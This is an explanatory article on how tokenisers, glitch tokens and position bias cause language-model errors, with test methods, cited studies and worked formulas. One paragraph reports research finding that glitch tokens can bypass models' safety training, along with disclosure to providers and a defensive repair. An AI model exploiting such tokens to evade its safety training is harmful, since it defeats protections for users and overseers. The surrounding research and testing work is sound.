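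The fragments still carry information. Most characters contain a radical, a component that often hints at the meaning. The characters for "tea" and "stem", for example, both contain the radical for grass. When engineers assigned the byte codes, they arranged the characters by radical, so related characters often begin with the same bytes. In GPT-4, the characters for "tea" and "stem" begin with the same token. Two characters that share a first token also share a radical about 70% of the time in GPT-4 and 94% in GPT-4o, compared with 2% for random pairs.

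Haslett used the exceptions to test whether the models rely on this pattern. He asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 whether two characters had the same radical, how similar their meanings were, and which of five characters did not belong with the rest. Where tokens and radicals disagreed, the tokens systematically misled all three models. The models were also less accurate on characters encoded as a single token than on characters split into several. GPT-4o likewise had trouble with long tokens in CharBench. A larger vocabulary encodes text in fewer tokens, but each token then hides more of its contents. Similar tests on word endings in twelve European languages gave similar results, so the effect is not limited to Chinese.

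Splitting also makes the same text longer for the model in some languages than in others. "Government" is a single token in GPT-4, while one Chinese character usually takes two or three. The 89% overstates the problem for ordinary text, because it counts rare characters as much as common ones, which are more likely to have their own token. A Chinese character also carries more meaning than an English letter, so the fair comparison is between translations of the same text. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) made this comparison and found differences in length of up to 15 times. Users of the languages that need the most tokens pay more where the price depends on tokens, wait longer for an answer and reach the model's maximum input length sooner. A long document in one of these languages may lose its beginning when the English version would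 fit. The larger vocabulary of GPT-4o has reduced the gap for Chinese.

### Spelling the word out and asking again

To find out whether tokens are behind a mistake with letters, separate the letters and repeat the question. With spaces between them, each letter of "s t r a w b e r r y" gets its own token. "Strawberry" itself is a bad choice by now, because recent training text is full of the question and its answer. An invented word such as "blorrenaster" is better. Ask each of these in about twenty fresh sessions, with the reasoning effort as low as the model allows:

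- How many r's are in the word, written normally?
- How many r's are in the word, written with spaces?
- Spell the word letter by letter, then count the r's.

If the model fails on the first version but succeeds on the second, it can count letters when they are shown to it, and the difficulty was in getting from the tokens to the letters. If it also succeeds on the third, it could spell the word but did not use the spelling when answering at once. Singh and Strouse found the same with numbers, which GPT-3.5 could regroup when it wrote them out but did not regroup otherwise. If the model fails on all three, the problem may be with counting. CharBench gives some evidence for this, since the models' errors rose with the number of letters to count.

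Success with the spaced word still does not prove that the tokeniser caused the original mistake. The spaces add tokens, which give the model more positions at which to compute. They also produce unusual text, which is why Uzan and Pinter avoided this method and studied unaltered words. One control for the extra positions is to leave the word whole and add a row of ten dots after it. If the dots help as much as the spaces, the improvement came from the extra positions rather than the separated letters.

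Models that reason before answering can apply the remedy themselves by writing the letters into their working, where each becomes a token that attention can reach. In 2025, Sims and colleagues found OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, promising on such questions, but thought the size and training it required were out of proportion to the task. CharBench covers no reasoning models, and its newest entries, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, date from 2024, so GPT-4o's 89.5% is no guide to how a 2026 model would perform, with or without reasoning. Running the same few hundred invented words at the lowest and highest reasoning effort would give a current figure. A large gap between the two results would mean that the model still has to write the letters down before it can count them, and that the old mistakes will return in an application that switches reasoning off to save money.

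## Words and symbols that make a model produce nonsense

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Cooper and Watkins, 2023) described strings that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail in a previously undocumented way. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a space in front, which is a single token in those models. According to the Russian technology site AndroidInsider.ru, ChatGPT dodged questions about it, gave irrelevant answers or substituted a different word.

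Many of the strings also made GPT-3 give varying answers at temperature zero, probably because of rounding. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) cites research showing that such tokens make a model's next prediction more uncertain. This makes near-ties between candidate tokens more common, and when two tokens are nearly tied, small rounding differences on a busy server can change which one the model picks.

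### How a token can miss its training

SolidGoldMagikarp is an under-trained token, meaning that it is in the model's vocabulary but rarely or never appeared in the training data. This can happen because developers build the tokeniser separately, usually from a smaller collection of text than the model is trained on. A string that is common in the tokeniser's text gets its own token even if it is almost absent from the model's training data. Many of the strings found in 2023 were Reddit usernames.

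A single document can add strange tokens to a model's vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) could trace the strangest tokens of StarCoder2, a programming model, because its developers published the tokeniser's data. Several very long tokens came from one file that repeated Lorem ipsum text without spaces to show how long a Java variable name can be. A group of Swiss German words came from a list of Wordle solutions.

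Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments of longer entries in the vocabulary. In the small vocabulary built by hand earlier, "berr" became entry 12 as a step towards "berry". Once "berry" has its own entry, the tokeniser uses "berr" only for words such as "berries", and if the training text contains no such words, entry 12 never appears in it. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, contains "TheNitrome", a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan".

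Training adjusts a token's embedding only when the token appears in the input. If the token never appears, its embedding keeps its small random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which makes weights slightly smaller at every step. When a user types the token's text, the model receives a vector that contains almost no information about it.

Two comparisons show how much it matters whether a model and its tokeniser learned from the same text. GPT-J and Phi-2 reuse GPT-2's tokeniser but learned from other text. SolidGoldMagikarp is under-trained in both, although it did not fail Land and Bartolo's test in GPT-2 itself. GPT-NeoX 20B learned from the same text as its tokeniser, and only 1% of its suspicious tokens were under-trained, compared with 18% for OLMo, which uses the same tokeniser but learned from different text.

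### Finding the tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo search a model's vocabulary in three steps.

1. **Sort the vocabulary.** Turn each token into text and tokenise that text again. If a different number comes back, ordinary text can never produce the token, so the search leaves it out. It also leaves out tokens that hold only part of a character.
2. **Rank the rest by their embeddings.** Most models have one table for reading tokens and another for scoring them. In these models, the indicator is the length of the token's row E in the input table, and a short row suggests little training:

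   ‖E‖ = √(E₁² + E₂² + … )

   Some models, including GPT-2 and Google's Gemma, use one table for both purposes. Here the indicator is the distance between a token's row and u, the average row of tokens known to be unused:

   distance = 1 − (E · u) / (‖E‖ ‖u‖)

3. **Test the suspects.** Take the 2% of tokens that look least trained and check whether the model can repeat them.

The distance in step 2 works because training lowers the score of every token that is not the correct next one. An unused token is never correct, so training keeps pushing its row the same way, and all unused rows end up pointing in a similar direction. For example, if u is (1, 2), the row (2, 4) points the same way, so its distance is 0, while the row (2, −1) is at right angles, so its distance is 1.

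For the repeat test, Land and Bartolo use three prompts that practically force the model to write the token. One describes a device that always repeats its input and gives a long series of identical examples. The model writes three tokens after each prompt. If the tested token's probability stays below 1% at all of these positions, they count it as confirmed.

Because OLMo's training data is public, researchers could check the method against it. The indicators correlated with how often each token occurred in training, even for tokens that weren't among the rarest. The repeat test was run on all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191. Testing only the top 2% would have found about 90% of those.

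| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | RandomRedditor |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | SolidGoldMagikarp |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | FFIRMED |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | medscimonit |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | Mediabestanden |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | krvldkf |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | ForCanBeConvertedToF |
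| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | AcceptedLoading |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | EnglishChoose |

Land and Bartolo put the usual share of failing tokens at 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The count for Qwen is probably too low, because 83% of the tested tokens failed and more are likely just below the 2% cutoff. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary but very different counts, so the tokeniser alone doesn't determine how many tokens fail.

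Outsiders can test a closed model by asking it to repeat strings. Land and Bartolo asked commercial models to reformat a list of strings in a short program and copy each one exactly. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of the strings, and sometimes could not then tell their wrong copies from the originals. GPT-4o had a new vocabulary with its own bad tokens, several of them apparently from Chinese advertisements. Claude 2.1 failed on some candidate strings, and the Claude 3 models failed on none.

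### Twenty bad tokens or 4,743?

Fan and colleagues asked each model once, at temperature zero, to repeat each token, and counted any unexpected output as a failure. By this test, about 15% of the usable tokens in the chat version of Llama 2 7B are glitch tokens (4,743 of 31,771). Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 glitch tokens in the base version, which has the same vocabulary.

Most of the difference must come from the tests. Land and Bartolo note that models often drop the space at the start of a quoted string even when the token is normal, and a strict comparison would count that as an error. A fragment that the model "corrects" to a whole word would also fail the comparison. The larger number therefore measures how often the model miscopies a token, and under-training is only one possible cause.

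Large models still fail in this way. When asked to repeat "ennettuna", DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has 685 billion parameters, wrote "abcabcabcabc". When asked to spell "ispiele", it wrote "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". That token looks like the end of the German word *Beispiele* ("examples"), so the model seems to have learned roughly what it means but not how it is spelled.

GlitchCleaner, the repair method that Fan and colleagues propose, adds a small correction to the feed-forward parts of some later layers:

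W′ = W + λ · (α / r) · AB

W is the existing weight matrix, and A and B are two thin matrices that the researchers train on pairs of glitch tokens and correct answers. They set both α and r to 4, so α/r equals 1. The switch λ is 1 if the input contains a token from the list of known glitch tokens and 0 otherwise. On average over five models, the correction fixed 86.88% of the listed tokens, compared with 50.08% for GlitchProber, an earlier method. It slowed Llama 2 from 66.3 to 62.8 tokens per second on one GPU.

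Fan and colleagues built the training set from the same list of tokens that they then tried to repair, so the repair rate shows that the model learned to copy those tokens, but not that it would use them properly in a sentence. Scores on two general tests changed by less than half a point on average. Because 15% of Llama 2's vocabulary is on the list, ordinary questions probably trigger the correction sometimes.

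Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, treat glitch tokens as a security problem. They found that these tokens can bypass a model's safety training, and they informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Their detection framework, GlitchQuiz, is inspired by how people learn language, and they report that it finds glitch tokens more completely than earlier methods. Their repair, GlitchEdit, changes the embedding layer directly, without training, and reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 96.36% to 2.87%. The tests were designed to provoke unsafe answers, so the 96.36% figure does not measure how often they occur in everyday use.

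GlitchEdit alters only the embedding layer, so its success is good evidence that much of the problem starts there. But Tang and colleagues also report that the effect transfers between models with different tokenisers. Under-training does not explain this as easily, because a string that is one under-trained token in one model will usually be several ordinary tokens in another. The strangeness of the string itself may play a part in those cases.

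### The seahorse emoji

Under-trained tokens cause trouble when a model reads them, but a failure that people noticed in September 2025 arises when a model writes. According to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), a post on X on 6 September showed ChatGPT failing to recognise that there is no seahorse emoji. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes GPT-5's typical answer as a long string of horses, unicorns and sea animals interrupted by repeated corrections, and Claude did little better.

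Theia Vogel, an independent AI researcher, examined the seahorse emoji failure with the logit lens, which turns the vectors of intermediate layers into scores for tokens. According to *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026), she found that the vector in the late layers combined "seahorse" with "emoji". No token matched this combination, so the last step produced a nearby one, such as a horse or a tropical fish. The lens requires a model's weights, so this evidence comes from open models. The explanation for GPT-5 and Claude is inferred from their similar behaviour.

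*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation of the final step. To write "hello", a model has to build a vector similar to the row for "hello" in its output table. For an animal emoji, the vector is in practice something like the animal plus "emoji". The model then takes the dot product of this vector with the row of every token.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the vector has three entries, for "horse", "sea" and "emoji", and the model has built (1, 1.2, 2).

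| Token | Its row | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3.2 | 46% |
| Horse emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 37% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2.2 | 17% |

At temperature zero the model outputs the fish, and nothing in this step indicates that the best match is poor. A seahorse emoji with the row (1, 1, 1) would have scored 4.2 and won easily. With slightly different numbers the horse would score highest, which fits Spicker's remark that different models produce different wrong emoji.

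The wrong emoji then becomes part of the model's input, which now contains a promise of a seahorse followed by a fish. The likely continuation is a correction. The model then tries again and fails for the same reason, because the table has no seahorse emoji.

Spicker attributes the failure to the model's vocabulary and argues that its knowledge is correct, so that more factual training would not help. This goes too far in two ways. Most vocabularies contain single bytes, from which a model can assemble a character that has no token of its own, as it does with rare Chinese characters. The seahorse is missing from Unicode, the standard that gives every character its number, so no sequence of bytes would be right either. And a model that says the emoji exists has made a factual error. Gemini and Meta AI answered heise correctly, although they can't write a seahorse emoji any more than ChatGPT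 can. (Both also mentioned the online discussion of the subject, so they may have looked it up or learned it from newer text.)

The missing character explains why the attempt fails, but not why the model makes it. Vogel suggests two explanations based on the training data, in a passage that duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* reproduces. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, and the models may have learned this from them, or the models may have guessed, as people do, that one exists because so many other sea animals have one. A proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018. The logit lens can't distinguish between the two explanations, since both would produce the same combination in the late layers. Searching the public training text of a model like OLMo for claims about the emoji would be a first step towards telling them apart.

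Asking the model to answer only yes or no to whether the emoji exists separates the false belief from the failed attempt to write the emoji. If the model answers yes, the false belief is there before it has tried to write the emoji.

### Text that splits in the wrong place

Ordinary tokens can also cause trouble if the text stops at an unusual point. In the small vocabulary from the previous section, "strawberry" becomes 16, 15, 13, for "st", "raw" and "berry". If a prompt breaks off at "strawber", the tokeniser produces 16, 15, 11, because "ber" has its own entry. To finish the word, the model has to write "r" and "y" separately. This sequence never appeared in training, where the tokeniser always joined "berry" into entry 13, so the model gives the natural ending a low probability.

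A trailing space has a similar effect. In gpt-oss, the tokens for most common words include the space before them, while the lone space, token 220, came before a digit in the sample output for "2 + 2". After "The capital of France is", the model can write "Paris" with its space attached. With a space added at the end, the prompt ends in token 220, after which an ordinary word is unusual and a number or another odd continuation becomes more likely. This should matter little in a chat app, where a marker follows every message, but more in code completion and for developers who write the opening words of the model's answer themselves. Deleting the space, or completing the word, and counting the failures again would test the explanation.

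The same text can also split into different tokens when it is tokenised again. If the model finishes the cut-off word letter by letter, the reader sees "strawberry", but the word consists of five tokens, three from the prompt and two that the model wrote. When the harness sends the conversation back as text, the tokeniser splits the word into three tokens. The model then receives different token numbers for the same text, and the server can't reuse its stored keys and values from the first changed token onwards. This is one reason to save token numbers as well as text when reproducing a behaviour.

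Land and Bartolo found several faults of this kind in published models. The tokeniser behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for "$PostalCodesNL", but a space in front makes the string split differently, so a tester who adds one may miss the problem. Cohere's Command R has more than 1,400 emoji tokens that its developers added by hand and that its tokeniser never produces from text. OLMo has over 200 tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks that its tokeniser no longer produces, although the model saw many of them in training. An update to the tokeniser library partly caused this mismatch.

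### One Russian word

In October 2026 AndroidInsider.ru reported on a woman's post on X about asking ChatGPT to translate into Serbian a sentence containing "полупозвонок" (*polupozvonok*), the medical term for a malformed half-vertebra. She wrote that ChatGPT "hissed" at her for three screens instead of translating it. The site suggested a glitch token as a possible cause, but its reporter got a normal translation when he tried a similar sentence on his own phone. He found no comment from OpenAI.

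The glitch-token explanation has a weakness, which is that a rare word is different from an under-trained token. A string gets its own token because it was common in the tokeniser's data. A rare medical term probably wasn't, so the tokeniser probably split it into several pieces that also occur in other words. Models usually handle such words well. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* gives the example of "northeastern", which a tokeniser might split into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", though Llama models still seem to understand the whole word. For the explanation to work, one of the pieces of the Russian word would have to be under-trained.

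The rival causes lead to different predictions:

| Possible cause | What should happen on testing |
|---|---|
| An under-trained piece of the word | The same model version often fails on the word, even when asked only to repeat it, and on other words with that piece |
| A fault in the servers | Other prompts failed at the same time, and the problem has since ended |
| An unlucky random draw | The failure is rare and returns at a low rate in many fresh chats |
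| Something else in the input, such as earlier messages or saved memories | The sentence fails in her conversation and works in a new one |

The reporter's normal translation is some evidence against an under-trained piece, because the embeddings are part of the weights and so are the same for everyone on that model version. But he may have used a different version, and he tried only once. The site advises readers to repeat the request a couple of times in new chats. Three normal answers would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, and ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300.

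The post isn't enough to establish the cause, because it leaves out the model version, the full conversation and any ordinary answers to the same request. So many people use ChatGPT that even an extremely rare failure would happen to somebody who posts it, whatever word was in the sentence.

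## Information missed in the middle of long inputs

The place of a fact in a long input can decide whether a model uses it. To find out whether this is behind a wrong answer, move the same fact through the input and see whether the answers change:

1. Choose a long text and add an invented fact, so that the model can't know it from training.
2. Make five versions, with the fact near the start, a quarter of the way through, halfway, at three quarters and near the end. Leave everything else the same.
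3. Ask the same question about each version in fresh sessions, and plot the share of right answers against the position of the fact.
4. Ask the question without the text, then with only the sentence that contains the fact. These two results show the lowest and highest accuracy to expect.

Testing with one fact is not enough, because reliably telling 80% accuracy from 70% takes about 300 questions at each position. The saved input should also contain the whole text, because a harness that drops part of a long document produces the same symptom.

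### The U-shaped curve

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, ran the first systematic test of this kind. They gave each model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia, only one of which contained the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages, by the position of the passage containing the answer.

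| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's results form a U-shaped curve. When the answer was in the tenth passage, the model did slightly worse than with no passages at all. But even in 2023 the effect varied a good deal between models. Scores for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct changed by less than five points, and LongChat's hardly recovered when the answer was at the end.

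Liu and colleagues tested whether the U-shaped curve came from the order of the other passages, which ran from most to least relevant, since models may have learned that the first search results are the best. The curve remained, slightly flatter, when they shuffled these passages and told the models that the order was random. It also remained when they replaced the similar-looking passages with random Wikipedia ones. In a simpler test, the models had to find a random identifier in a long list of pairs and return its partner. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but GPT-3.5-Turbo still did worst in the middle of the list, so trouble understanding the passages can't be the whole explanation.

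### Newer models and harder tests

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-passage test with newer models. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the original test. The comparison is not exact because the questions were different. With 500 questions per position, a two-point gap could also be due to chance. Small models still showed a larger gap (6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B), and DeepSeek-V4's gap in Arabic was 6.2 points.

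Twenty short passages come to only about 3,000 tokens. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, went up to the maximum length that each of four commercial models accepts, using invented facts in the novels of Balzac:

- **Gemini 2.5 Flash** (up to a million tokens) and **DeepSeek-V3.2** (up to 128,000) found nearly every fact wherever it was.
- **GPT-5 mini** dropped to about 80% for facts halfway through the text.
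- **Claude Haiku 4.5** showed a clear U. On questions that required an inference from the facts, its accuracy fell to nearly 50% in the middle and rose again towards the end.

GPT-5 mini graded all the answers, including its own, which is a weakness of the study. The study also shows that a model may seem to miss a fact when it is only being cautious. At its maximum input length, GPT-5 mini reported 89% of the stated facts correctly with an ordinary prompt, but only 72% when the prompt told it to say if the answer was not in the text. Before concluding that a model missed a fact, a tester should remove any such instruction and ask again.

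Some tests find patterns other than the U. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-input tests, placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The models generally did best on facts near the end of the input, and for long inputs they often did better on facts in the middle than on facts at the start.

Finding a single fact has become too easy for some models. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) notes that Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 are nearly perfect at this even at their maximum length, but that accuracy can fall again when the task involves several facts. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes harder benchmarks:

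| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| BABILong | Solve simple reasoning puzzles whose sentences are scattered through book text, in inputs of up to a million tokens |
| RULER | Find facts that vary in number and difficulty |
| MRCR v2 | Reproduce one particular reply from a long conversation in which the user made the same request several times |
| GraphWalks | Follow connections through a long list of links |
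| Oolong | Combine information from labelled items across the input |

A low score on these tests does not necessarily mean that the model neglects the middle. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through the text. Haiku 4.5 scored 20% or less on the inference questions even when most of the facts were near the beginning and end, where a U-shaped bias should have helped it. That result comes from very few questions, but it suggests that combining distant facts is a separate difficulty.

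### When the order of options changes the choice

Position can also matter in short inputs. Li and colleagues took about 14,000 exam questions with four options and put the right answer at A every time, then at B, then C, then D. A model that ignores position would get the same score all four times. Qwen3-1.7B's scores differed by up to 15.3 points, and by up to 56.9 when the prompt included five solved examples. The examples may contribute to the bias, because their correct answers may not be spread evenly across the four letters.

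Larger models' scores varied less. DeepSeek-V4's scores differed by 8.1 points when it answered directly and by 1.5 when the prompt asked it to think step by step. GPT-5.2's scores differed by 2.2 to 8.1 points in English, depending on the prompt, but by 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning. Li and colleagues call models with a long reasoning mode "nearly immune" to the bias. Their multiple-choice evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to begin with and scored lower with the reasoning mode on.

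*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tried to bias Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro towards option B on medical questions, and found no net shift to B. Gemini's accuracy fell when B was right and rose when B was wrong, the opposite of what a bias towards B should produce.

These questions all have a correct answer. Position bias may affect a model's answers more when many options are acceptable. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) gave models a task of this kind, choosing promising materials from a list. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw the whole list of steels at once, it chose mostly from the beginning and almost never from beyond the first 100 entries. The effect was much weaker when it saw the candidates in small batches.

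Developers often use one model to judge which of two answers is better, and here too there may be no clear winner. They can check by asking twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. If answer A wins 60 of 100 comparisons when it comes first and 45 of 100 when it comes second, coming first adds 15 points, and A's fair score is the average, 52.5. A tester who only put A first would have reported a comfortable win for it.

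### How RoPE marks position

Most explanations of position bias involve RoPE, the positional encoding in gpt-oss and many other models. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair before the model computes the attention scores. At position i, the pair (x, y) becomes:

(x cos iθ − y sin iθ, x sin iθ + y cos iθ)

Here θ is a fixed angle per token, and each pair has its own. A query or key in gpt-oss has 64 entries and therefore 32 pairs. If the query is at position i and the key at position j, one pair contributes this much to their score:

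score = |q| |k| cos(φ + (i − j)θ)

|q| and |k| are the lengths of the two pairs, and φ is the angle between them before the rotation. Only the distance i − j appears in the formula, so moving both tokens 1,000 places along the text leaves the score unchanged.

The slowest pair typically turns by about 0.0001 radians per token. If a query and a key of length 1 point the same way (φ = 0), the pair contributes 1 at distance zero, 0.995 at 1,000 tokens and 0.54 at 10,000. This gives nearby text a mild advantage. Faster pairs make full turns over such distances, so their contribution rises and falls. The claim that RoPE favours recent text therefore depends on models relying mostly on the slow pairs, as some research suggests they do.

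### The causal mask and the residual connection

The causal mask has the opposite effect, favouring earlier tokens. Suppose an untrained model is given a four-token prompt, and every position attends equally to itself and all earlier ones. The first position attends only to itself, the second gives half its attention to each of the first two, and the last gives a quarter to each of the four.

In the second layer, the last position again averages the four vectors, but each now contains some of the first token, so that token's share of the average is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.52.

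| What the last position draws from | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, half of each output residual | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

In the bottom row, each layer's output is half the position's existing vector, carried over by the residual connection, and half the attention average. The last position now keeps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 of its own vector at each layer, or 0.39 after two layers. The tokens' influence follows a U shape, with the third token having the least.

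Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that without residual connections the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added. This may help to explain attention sinks, tokens that receive very large weights whatever they mean. They then added an encoding that lowers a score by m for every token of distance. The two effects compete, and the text with the most influence lies roughly this far back:

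distance = number of layers / (eᵐ − 1)

With m = 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens from the end of the input for 10 layers and 380 for 40. A stronger penalty moves the peak towards recent text, and more layers move it towards the start. RoPE has a similar but weaker effect.

Real models do not put all their weight on the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) explains this by including the residual connections, as in the bottom row of the table. The share that the residual carries matters a great deal. If it were half at every layer of a 24-layer model, only one part in 17 million of the last token's vector would pass straight through, and the advantage of recent text would disappear. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore measured the share at each layer of ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They used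 these measurements to predict how much each input position influences the model's next token, and compared the prediction with the measured influence.

The prediction's error is the average distance that influence would have to move to match the measurement, as a fraction of the text's length. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, the error was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with the residual share fixed at one half and 0.09 with the measured shares. For some models, the prediction ignored the text's content and used only the mask, the distance penalty and the residual shares, yet it came within 0.03 for one 36-layer model. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the attention part of six models, influence moved towards the start or the end as predicted in all 24 comparisons. Their main results use texts of only 256 tokens, though they also tested texts of 2,048.

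Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, objects that shares measured in trained models can't establish that architecture alone produces the U. He set the weights of Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer model, to random values and measured how much a small change to each input token affected the vector at the last position. The effect already followed a U across positions. Removing RoPE left the U almost the same, because random queries and keys have no preferred direction, so rotating them makes no difference on average. GPT-2 with random weights also showed a U.

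This is strong evidence that the U-shaped influence can arise without training data. The U shape also remained after training in Qwen2-0.5B, where the strongest position had about 100 times the influence of the weakest before training and about 1,000 times afterwards.

### From influence to wrong answers

Neither theory predicts how often a model will answer wrongly. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval errors for future work. Chowdhury says that he does not measure retrieval accuracy directly, yet in his conclusion he calls the lost-in-the-middle problem a "structural inevitability".

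A causal mask and residual connections do not always make a deep model lose facts in the middle of its input. DeepSeek-V3.2 has both, and it found nearly every fact wherever it appeared in the input. Llama 2 is a less clear case. Liu and colleagues found that its 7-billion-parameter version did best only with text near the end, while the 13- and 70-billion versions showed a U-shaped pattern, doing best with text near the start or the end. This difference fits the theories, which predict that extra layers increase the weight of early text, since the larger versions have more layers. But the mask and residual connections alone did not produce a U in the smallest version's answers.

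A model can find a fact in a region that has little influence on average. Most tokens in a long text are irrelevant to the question, but a trained attention head can give a relevant token a large weight wherever it appears, because the token's key matches the query. Chowdhury's formula leaves out this matching because it has almost no effect in a model with random weights. The profile of average influence therefore describes the model before training better than it describes the trained model's ability to look up facts.

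Liu and colleagues also tested Flan-UL2, which reads its input through an encoder without a causal mask. On inputs within the length used in training, its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with the position of the relevant information. This supports the view that the mask contributes to the problem. But on longer inputs, Flan-UL2 also did worse when that information was in the middle, so a model can develop the weakness without a causal mask on its input.

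*SATFormer* (2026) provides more direct evidence about the connections between layers by comparing small models with different connections. All of them were trained on inputs of 4,000 tokens, then tested on inputs of that length and longer. For facts in the middle of the text, the ordinary transformer's accuracy fell from 68.0% at 4,000 tokens to 7.3% at 32,000, while that of a design called MUDDFormer fell from 88.7% to 65.3%. So the connections can make a large difference to whether a model finds a fact, at least beyond its training length. The experiment does not test the U because it leaves out facts at the very start and end. The paper's stated reason for leaving out the start is that the models mostly failed there, which is hard to reconcile with an advantage for early text.

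### Explanations from training data

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks and controlled the position of the answer. Each network read eight labelled items and had to give the label that matched a ninth. When the answer was equally likely to be at any position in training, no U-shaped pattern appeared. It appeared when the answer was always at the first or last item and the network had a positional encoding. With a causal mask and no encoding, the network learned to favour only the first item. In these networks, the U-shaped pattern therefore depended on both the training data and the architecture. However, the networks had no residual connections, which produce the advantage for recent text according to the later theories.

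Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, attribute the U to the demands of the training tasks. Training on tasks that require information from far back led models to favour the start, training on tasks that mostly require recent information led them to favour the end, and training on both produced the U. Predicting ordinary text may require both kinds of information, since the next word usually depends on the last few sentences and sometimes on a title or an opening paragraph. Salvatore and colleagues also found that an architecture that generates text in one direction strengthens the preference for the start.

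Instruction training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, is a less likely cause. It might have taught models to concentrate on the start of a prompt, where people often put instructions. But Liu and colleagues found the same U-shaped pattern in MPT-30B before instruction training, when the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was nearly 10 points, compared with about 4 afterwards.

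The architecture probably puts the middle of the input at a disadvantage before training begins, and the training data then determine how much of that disadvantage remains. This would explain why models with similar designs range from a clear U-shaped curve to no visible effect. A stronger test would train several models on the same data with different residual shares, repeat this with answers spread evenly through the training texts, and measure accuracy rather than influence.

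### What the remedies show about the cause

Some remedies change only the training. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes further training of Mistral-7B on artificial questions whose answers depended on segments of about 128 tokens in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model, FILM-7B, largely overcame the loss of information in the middle. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B at first gave low probabilities to correct answers when the relevant fact was 30% to 80% of the way through the input. More training on long texts reduced the problem.

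These results show that the architecture does not prevent a model from using information in the middle of a long input. But the weakness may not come from a lack of suitable data, because training can compensate for a problem with another cause. For example, extra training on randomly split text taught GPT-2 about the letters that its tokeniser hides.

Other remedies change the attention weights. Chowdhury cites Hsieh and colleagues (2024), who estimated how much attention each position receives regardless of its content and subtracted that amount, which improved the use of information in the middle of the input. Because they intervened on the suspected mechanism in a trained model, this is good evidence that attention's bias toward certain positions causes some of the errors. It doesn't show whether the bias came from the architecture or from training. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient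 for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) lists similar corrections, including one that rescales the attention weights on the first token.

Users of a closed model can only change the input. Liu and colleagues tried putting the question before the data as well as after it, which should help if the causal mask is the cause. With 300 pairs of random identifiers, the accuracy of the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo rose to 100%, from 45.6% at the worst position. With Wikipedia passages, the same change made almost no difference. So the mask explains much of the failure to look up an identifier, but something else must explain most of the failure with passages.

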